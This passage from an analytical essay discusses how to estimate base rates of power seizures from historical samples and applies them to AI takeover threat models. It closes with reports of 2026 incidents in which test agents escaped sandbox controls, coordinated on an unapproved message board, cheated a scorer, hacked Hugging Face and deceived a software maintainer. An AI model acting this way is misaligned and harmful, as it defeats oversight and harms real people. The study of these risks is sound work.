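| Outcome differs most | 65.1 | 12.8 |
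| At random | 9.1 | 17.3 |

The best rules for choosing cases ignore the outcome. Adding outcome information to a good rule made it several times worse, contrary to the common intuition that one should compare a seizure with a non-seizure. Plümper and colleagues advise picking cases where the cause differs greatly. If the cause matters, the outcomes will probably differ too.

The very large errors are a poor guide to how a typical random pair performs. The estimated effect is the difference between the two outcomes divided by the difference between the two causes. When a random pair has almost the same level of the cause, the divisor is close to zero, and a few such pairs can dominate the average. That is probably why the error for random choice rose when there were more cases to choose from. By a rough calculation from the same assumptions, half of all random pairs would miss the true effect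 by more than about 1.5, compared with about 0.25 for the best rule. That gap is sixfold, while the gap in the table is 48-fold.

When Plümper and colleagues made the outcome a simple yes or no, the error of the better rules roughly doubled, so they advise against reducing a graded outcome to two categories if it can be avoided. They also found that all the rules did worse when the cause was closely tied to the other factor. This is a serious problem for studies of power shifts, because crises, wars and rising armies tend to come together.

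These simulations test ways to find a cause. The rule that performed best would be a bad way to estimate a base rate, because it deliberately picks extreme cases. A researcher who compared the fastest military build-up on the list with the slowest would learn something about whether build-ups lead to coups, but not how often coups happen.

Random selection gives a fair estimate of a base rate as long as the sample is large. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) showed the problem with small samples by drawing random samples of a variable that ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. The averages of 500 samples of 1,000 cases each clustered tightly around the true value, with a standard deviation of about 0.009. The averages of 500 samples of five cases each had a mean of 0.508, also close to the true value, but their standard deviation was 0.128,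 so any one sample could be well off.

The same problem affects a count of seizures. If the true base rate is 20 per cent, a random sample of five shifts will contain no seizures about a third of the time. About a quarter of the time it will contain two or more, giving an estimate of at least 40 per cent. Reducing the margin of error to about five points either way takes around 250 cases. Seawright and Gerring conclude that researchers who study only a few cases should choose them deliberately. Herron and Quinn found that random choice beat most other methods with as few as five or seven cases. Plümper and colleagues reply that this is consistent with their results, which concern only samples of two cases.

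### An invented sample of forty shifts

In this made-up example, a researcher follows the steps above and gets a sample of 40 gradual shifts, 8 of which ended in a seizure. The base rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 11 to 35 per cent.

If the list contains every case in the period, there is no sampling error in the usual sense, because nobody drew a sample. The interval is still useful if the 40 cases came from a process that could easily have turned out somewhat differently and will go on producing cases. Anyone forecasting the next case has to assume something like this.

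Suppose the researcher loosens the definition of a seizure to include leaders who took control through a long series of small illegal steps, as well as handovers made with troops in the streets. The historical facts are the same, but the count rises to 16 and the rate doubles to 40 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 26 to 55 per cent. The interval for the strict count excludes 40 per cent because it accounts only for chance and takes the definition as given.

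Censored cases add another range of estimates. Suppose five of the 32 shifts without a seizure are censored. Leaving them out gives 8 seizures in 35 cases, or 23 per cent. If all five eventually ended in a seizure, the rate would be 13 in 40, or 33 per cent. If none did, it would stay at 20 per cent.

A better method counts the years during which each shift could have ended in a seizure. If the 40 shifts lasted 1,600 years in total, 8 seizures amount to one every 200 years, or 0.5 per cent a year. A censored case adds only its observed years to the total. At that rate, a shift lasting 30 years has about a 14 per cent chance of ending in a seizure, and one lasting 60 years about 26 per cent. This also makes long and short shifts comparable, which a simple count of cases doesn't. But the method assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that the censored shifts were no more likely to end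 in a seizure than the others. The second assumption fails if, for example, foreign armies tend to invade states that are already close to a coup.

Counting linked cases as one can raise or lower the estimated rate of seizure. If ten of the quiet shifts were colonies that one empire released within two years, counting them as one raises the rate from 8 seizures in 40 cases to 8 in 31. If four of the seizures were coups in neighbouring countries, each inspired by the last, counting those as one lowers the rate to 5 in 37.

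| How the invented sample is counted | Seizures | Cases | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | 8 | 40 | 20% | 11–35% |
| Looser definition | 16 | 40 | 40% | 26–55% |
| Strict, five censored cases left out | 8 | 35 | 23% | 12–39% |
| Strict, all five censored cases end in seizure | 13 | 40 | 33% | 20–48% |
| Strict, ten linked quiet cases counted as one | 8 | 31 | 26% | 14–43% |
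| Strict, four linked seizures counted as one | 5 | 37 | 14% | 6–28% |

Merging linked cases completely is too severe, since the ten colonies did not have exactly the same history. Survey statisticians use a formula for partial links: if the correlation between each pair of m cases is r, they count as about m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent cases. Ten colonies with a correlation of 0.2 count as 3.6 cases, and with a correlation of 0.5 only 1.8. The researcher has to estimate r, which is difficult with so few groups, but even a rough guess is better than treating the colonies as ten cases or as one.

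### Which past cases resemble a new one

Even with a well-made list, a forecaster still has to decide which cases should inform a forecast about a new one. This is called the reference class problem. The logician John Venn gave an example in the nineteenth century. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both figures can be correct, but an Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both classes, so the figures alone don't settle whether he should go.

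The same happens in the invented sample. Suppose the losing party had a home country elsewhere in 20 of the 40 shifts, and 2 of those 20 ended in a seizure (10 per cent). Suppose also that the gaining party had its own armed force in 10 shifts, and 5 of those ended in a seizure (50 per cent). The forecast for a new case with both features could be 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and each figure would come from a correct count.

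The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer cases. If only three shifts on the list have both features and one ended in a seizure, the rate is 33 per cent, with an interval from about 6 to 79, which rules out almost nothing. The researcher still has to decide when the statistics stop being reliable, and there is no sharp line.

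A statistical model can combine the two features without many cases that have both, if we assume that each feature affects the risk in the same way whether or not the other is present. But a common rule of thumb is to have about ten seizures for each factor in such a model, and the strict count includes only eight.

The choice of reference class can matter more than anything else in the forecast. For the rivalry between the United States and China, one list of great powers suggests a 75 per cent chance of war and the other suggests 6 to 22 per cent. Adding more cases to either list would not settle which one applies. A forecaster can at best identify the features of the new case that are likely to affect the outcome, justify them without relying on how the past cases ended, and show the rate for each class that has those features.

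### A base rate for jumps in technology

AI Impacts, the group for which Kokotajlo wrote about the conquistadors, has tried to count sudden jumps in past technologies to learn whether AI was likely to improve abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new invention raised it by 120 units at once, that would be a jump of 120 years.

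*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 37 technological trends. It identifies ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress to some measure at once, and another five that added between ten and a hundred years. It also lists 53 smaller or less certain events. Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors were among the early examples of large jumps.

The numerical definition is much better than a list of famous inventions because it can exclude cases that people expected to qualify. Penicillin and the Haber process, which made cheap fertiliser possible, turned out not to be jumps. A list of seizures compiled from memory has no test that could exclude cases in this way.

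AI Impacts began by looking for abrupt technological change. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it gathered about ninety suggestions of possible cases, many of them from a Facebook question, a Quora question and personal contacts. The project also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, but paid nothing for examples of steady improvement.

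AI Impacts acknowledges that its study is not a rigorous estimate of how often jumps occur in arbitrary trends, because it did not choose arbitrary trends. People suggested technologies that they thought had changed suddenly, so jumps are probably less common among technologies in general than in this collection. The study's ten events in 37 trends therefore don't give a base rate of 27 per cent. They don't give the share of these trends that jumped either, because one trend can contain several jumps and one invention can affect several trends.

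A fairer version would draw trends at random from a large collection of performance records compiled for another purpose. It would then count jumps per year of record, since a trend covering four centuries has had far more chances to jump than one covering thirty years. The definition of a jump could stay the same.

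## What a fair sample could say about AI transitions

A fair sample of past power shifts could give forecasters a starting estimate of how likely a gradual AI transition is to contain a decisive opportunity to defect. The cases that writers on AI usually cite cannot do this. Before adjusting for what they know about AI, someone who has mostly read about Rome and Germany might start at 80 per cent, and someone who has mostly read about Britain and the Gold Coast might start at 20.

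The base rate of seizures can understate how often a shift of power creates an opportunity for one, because a party can have an opportunity and not take it. A general who could have taken the capital but went home counts as a negative case. If 20 per cent of the shifts in a sample ended in a seizure, and the gaining parties took half of their opportunities, then 40 per cent of the shifts contained an opportunity. Nobody can say with much confidence how many untried seizures would have succeeded, so the base rate is best treated as a minimum for the share of shifts that contained an opportunity.

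The difference between having an opportunity to seize power and taking it matters even more with AI. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith points out that once an AI could take over, whether it does depends on how it makes choices, not on its abilities. Generals who went home instead of seizing power are weak evidence about how an AI would choose, because many of them relied on officers who might have refused to follow and had families and careers to lose.

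### How much the starting estimate matters

Bayes's rule gives the size of the adjustment, and it is simplest to apply using odds. An estimate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1 that an opportunity will arise, and 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. The rule multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if an opportunity were coming than if none were. Evidence that would be more likely if none were coming therefore lowers the odds.

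In an invented example, a study finds that several AI developers will probably stay level with one another for years. If this finding is twice as likely when no opportunity is coming as when one is, the forecaster who started at 80 per cent drops to odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The one who started at 20 per cent drops to odds of 1 to 8, or 11 per cent. If the finding is instead 50 times as likely, their estimates fall to 7 and 0.5 per cent.

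| Evidence about AI | Starting from 80% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| Weak, against an opportunity (2 to 1) | 67% | 11% |
| Weak, for an opportunity (2 to 1) | 89% | 33% |
| Strong, against an opportunity (50 to 1) | 7% | 0.5% |
| Strong, for an opportunity (50 to 1) | 99.5% | 93% |

When the evidence is weak, the two forecasters end up more than 50 percentage points apart, so the historical base rate largely decides what they conclude. Strong evidence brings them within 7 points of each other, but the base rate can still matter, because one puts the risk at 7 per cent, about 15 times the other's 0.5 per cent. Someone willing to pay for expensive precautions only when the risk of catastrophe is at least 2 per cent would pay at 7 per cent but not at 0.5 per cent.

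The evidence about AI is probably closer to the weak kind at present, since nobody has observed a system that could take control of a country. The good behaviour of current systems adds little evidence, because they could behave well for now whether or not an opportunity to seize power is coming.

A forecaster also has to decide how closely the past cases resemble an AI transition, which is the reference class problem again. Suppose both forecasters think there is an even chance that history is no guide at all, and would estimate 50 per cent in that case. Their starting estimates then become 65 and 35 per cent instead of 80 and 20. Even a perfect sample would move their estimates only half as far as it would if they were sure that history was a guide.

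### One moment or many

The calculation assumes that an opportunity either arises or doesn't. Carlsmith notes that this is a simplification, because an attempt to take over succeeds with some probability. Each AI system in a series may be likelier to succeed than the last, with no point at which one clearly gains the ability. He adds that people won't necessarily know when the first real opportunity has come.

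He thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI could ever take over, and that this is possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough. He is less hopeful about groups of AIs, and expects that if development does not slow, some set of them will eventually be able to take over by coordinating. Security tools that are not agents, and technologies that favour defence over attack, might reduce the need to rely on some AIs to restrain others.

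An attempt by one AI might also set off attempts by others that had no plan to act together. They might join in the hope of sharing the gains, or because they feared that people would catch the first one and then tighten controls on the rest.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes both a slow loss of control and a sudden one. The slow version begins because AI is better at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as profit or reported crime, than goals that are hard to measure, such as actual safety. Companies and governments increasingly pursue the measurable goals. People get richer for a while, and some sense that something is wrong, but there may never be a point when everyone agrees.

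The sudden version begins when training produces systems that seek influence. Doing well in training is a good way to get influence, so these systems look the same as the ones people wanted. They make themselves useful until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then start the failures. Christiano also imagines a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

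A historical sample would record no seizure in that last case if its criteria required the gaining party to use or threaten force, even though the leaders had lost control of their army. A sample meant to inform forecasts about AI would need to count the failure of an order as a possible decisive event.

One objection to the sudden version is that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would police one another. Nobody worries that every world leader will launch a coup on the same day, though they all could. The objection is reasonable, but military commanders across China did something similar after President Yuan Shikai died in 1916. They took provinces for themselves and fought one another for more than a decade. They needed no common plan, because each could see that the central government had become too weak to stop him.

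The Mughal empire in India broke up more slowly. After 1707 the governors of Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad stopped obeying the emperor in most matters, though they still acknowledged him. A sample limited to cases with one gaining party and one losing party could miss both China and the Mughals, so it should also include cases where several parties gained power, even if they were rivals.

### Whether many AIs would keep the peace

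People who expect a peaceful transition argue mainly from the losses that fighting causes. One version of their argument is that the easier a takeover becomes, the less an AI gains from it, because the stronger side can already get nearly everything by bargaining. In the model used earlier for kings and their subjects, suppose AIs would win a war against people with a probability of 99 per cent, and each side would lose 2 per cent of everything there is by fighting. War is then worth 97 per cent to the AIs, so they would prefer any deal that gave them more than that.

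With the same numbers, peace might guarantee people very little. They would expect to lose more from war than they gained, so they would accept any share, even nothing. Any division that leaves them between 0 and 3 per cent keeps the peace. A 3 per cent share need not mean poverty. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, that share would be three times the size of today's whole economy. But nothing in the model makes their share 3 per cent rather than zero.

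Critics of the peaceful view doubt that the bargain would hold. If AIs could take everything by acting together, they could also divide it among themselves, and would have little reason to include people. Misaligned systems might obey the law only until they could break it unpunished. One proposed remedy is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that they gain more from continuing to trade than from ending it. This might help while people still have something to trade.

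*The Polarity Problem* makes a different case for having many AIs, one that does not depend on the AIs obeying the law. If there is only one superintelligent AI and it has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human aims, the chance of a safe outcome is about 10 per cent. If there are many such AIs and a tenth of them share human aims, people have some powerful allies. People could also matter as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

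How much this helps depends on whether the AIs' aims are linked. If 20 AIs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being well disposed, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one is. If all 20 learned from the same data by the same methods, they might all turn out alike, and the chance would then be close to 10 per cent. Counting AIs as separate parties raises the same difficulty as counting French colonies. Carlsmith treats copies of one system that pursue the same results in the world as a single agent, however many are running.

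Trade may do less to prevent conflict in a world of many AIs than it does between two parties. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* cites research finding that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many partners can raise it. A country with many partners depends less on peace with any one of them. Similarly, an AI that could trade with other AIs would have less reason to stay on good terms with people.

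Much of this disagreement is about how easy a takeover would be. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice about whether to try is much more complicated. A historical base rate might help a little, since past seizures were rarely easy.

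Some defenders of AI development also complain that their critics lack evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they consider the nearest thing to a standard case for catastrophe. They write for Mechanize, an AI company with a commercial interest in the answer. Their complaint is fair about forecasts, but it applies equally to a confident prediction of peace.

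### Losing power without a seizure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the world even if no AI tried to take it. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AIs did most of the work, companies would have less reason to sell what people want, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

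Anyone who resisted this would lose ground to those who didn't. People also couldn't easily use one institution to rescue another, since companies that profited from replacing workers would spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even become richer, but their share of influence over what happens keeps shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Both can happen without a decisive event, so both would be classified as peaceful in a sample that recorded only seizures.

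Bales asks whether people would lose power if AIs gained a great deal of it. He thinks those who infer this often confuse two meanings of power. Gaining power over someone always reduces that person's power, but gaining the power to do things need not. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes richer and more influential, and patients gain too. AIs could therefore become very powerful without people losing anything, unless the AIs also wanted to control people or took resources people needed.

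Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. People suffer domination when AIs hold illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they can no longer build good lives, and disenfranchisement when they have no real say in the direction of civilisation. One can occur without another. He imagines a future in which people keep the Earth and live well on it while AIs settle the rest of the galaxy. People would not be incapacitated, but they would have no influence over most of what happened.

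Bales thinks the worst losses become plausible mainly if some AIs have long-term goals that require enormous resources. He considers the arguments for expecting such AIs speculative and the question unsettled, and is himself sceptical. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on such AIs, because in their account ordinary competition causes the losses. Doubts about ambitious AIs therefore do not answer it. A better answer would be evidence that people keep their influence after others stop needing their work.

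Past shifts vary on both outcomes, and the two do not always go together:

| Shift | How it ended | What the losing party kept |
|---|---|---|
| British Crown, from 1689 | Step by step | Throne, palaces and a public income |
| Tenants in the Scottish Highlands, from about 1750 | Evictions over about a century, mostly lawful | Often neither land nor home |
| Japan's shoguns, 1868 | Seizure and a short civil war | The last shogun kept his life and later became a prince |
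| Inca rulers, 1532 to 1572 | Seizure | Nothing |

Recording whether the losing party was ruined, as well as whether power was seized, can change the conclusion a good deal. In the invented sample of 40 shifts, 8 ended in a seizure. Suppose the losing party kept almost nothing in 6 of those 8 and in 12 of the other 32. The seizure rate would still be 20 per cent, but the losing party would have been ruined in 18 of the 40 cases, or 45 per cent, and two-thirds of those losses would have happened without a seizure.

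### Which past cases would be informative

The Highland tenants are an informative case because their landlords had stopped needing them. Until the middle of the eighteenth century, clan chiefs wanted tenants who could fight. After the rising of 1745 failed, the government broke the clans' military power, and many landlords came to care more about rent than about having fighting men. Sheep farming often brought in more money than the tenants did. Eviction parties sometimes burned houses, but the landlords generally had the legal right to evict and had no need to seize anything.

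Researchers building a sample for AI should use evidence from the start of each shift to record whether the gaining party still depended on the losing party for anything, such as labour, soldiers or taxes. They should not assume in advance whether such dependence makes a seizure more or less likely. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed protects people. Bales points out that it also gives others a reason to control them, and that an AI far more capable than people might have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. Such an AI would have less reason to dominate people, but also less reason to avoid harming them.

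The Spanish forced people in the Andes to work in silver mines because they needed workers, while Highland landlords removed tenants they no longer needed. A group that is needed may therefore be more likely to be dominated but less likely to be expelled, which is another reason to use more than one category when coding what the losing party kept.

The other feature to record is whether the gaining parties could coordinate. Officers in one army can plan a coup in private and expect others to obey, whereas the Mughal governors were far apart and had rival interests. Researchers could then take the shifts with many gaining parties and compare those where the parties could act together with those where they couldn't, which is close to Carlsmith's distinction between coordinated and uncoordinated takeovers. Counting the gaining parties would not be enough, because ten generals under one commander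 might behave as one party.

Restricting the sample to cases with both features would leave very few. More seriously, history has no case in which the gaining side needed no people at all. Even the most brutal governments have needed soldiers, officials and farmers, and Kulveit and colleagues note that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A landlord who evicted his tenants still needed other people to buy his wool. Forecasts about a world where AIs can do nearly all the work therefore go beyond what even a fair historical sample could contain.

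### An attack and a count from 2026

Evidence from AI systems could eventually replace some of this reasoning from history, but it has the same selection problem. Two events in July 2026 show the difference between a single incident and a count of incidents.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that arose during OpenAI's own testing. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet during tests of hacking ability. They communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible, and the models were running under reduced safeguards.

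Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated on a shared message board nobody had approved. Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board. The agents first found a way to cheat on the test, then worked together to trick the program that scored it.

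One of the investigators called the attack a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack is very good evidence that AI agents can find a way to coordinate when their developers meant to keep them apart, which matters for whether a group of AIs could ever act together. But the agents were trying to do well on a test, not to take control from people.

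We can learn almost nothing from the attack about how often such things happen. People know about it because it ended in a break-in at another company. To estimate a rate, we would need to count all the comparable tests that OpenAI and other developers ran, including those in which agents had the same chance and did nothing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. It is also unclear whether 1,200 agents sharing one message board count as 1,200 cases or one.

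The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to giving a rate. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge in simulated networks and ran it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

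This count includes the 112 runs in which AISI found nothing of the kind. It also lets readers compare models, since AISI reports how many runs two of them had:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall 8 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of models. A test with only Mythos 5 would have given a figure more than twice as high. The usual 95 per cent interval for 10 runs in 122 is about 4 to 14 per cent, but it is valid only if the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

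The rate also does not apply to the versions of these agents that the public can use, because AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by exceeding its limits. That probably raised the rate, although some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people, and AISI is unsure how far they understood that their targets were real.

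AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Rerunning the challenge with the filters on, or with correct instructions every time, would show how much each condition contributed. Even then, the result would be more relevant to whether AIs would take an opportunity than to whether one will arise. AISI is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.
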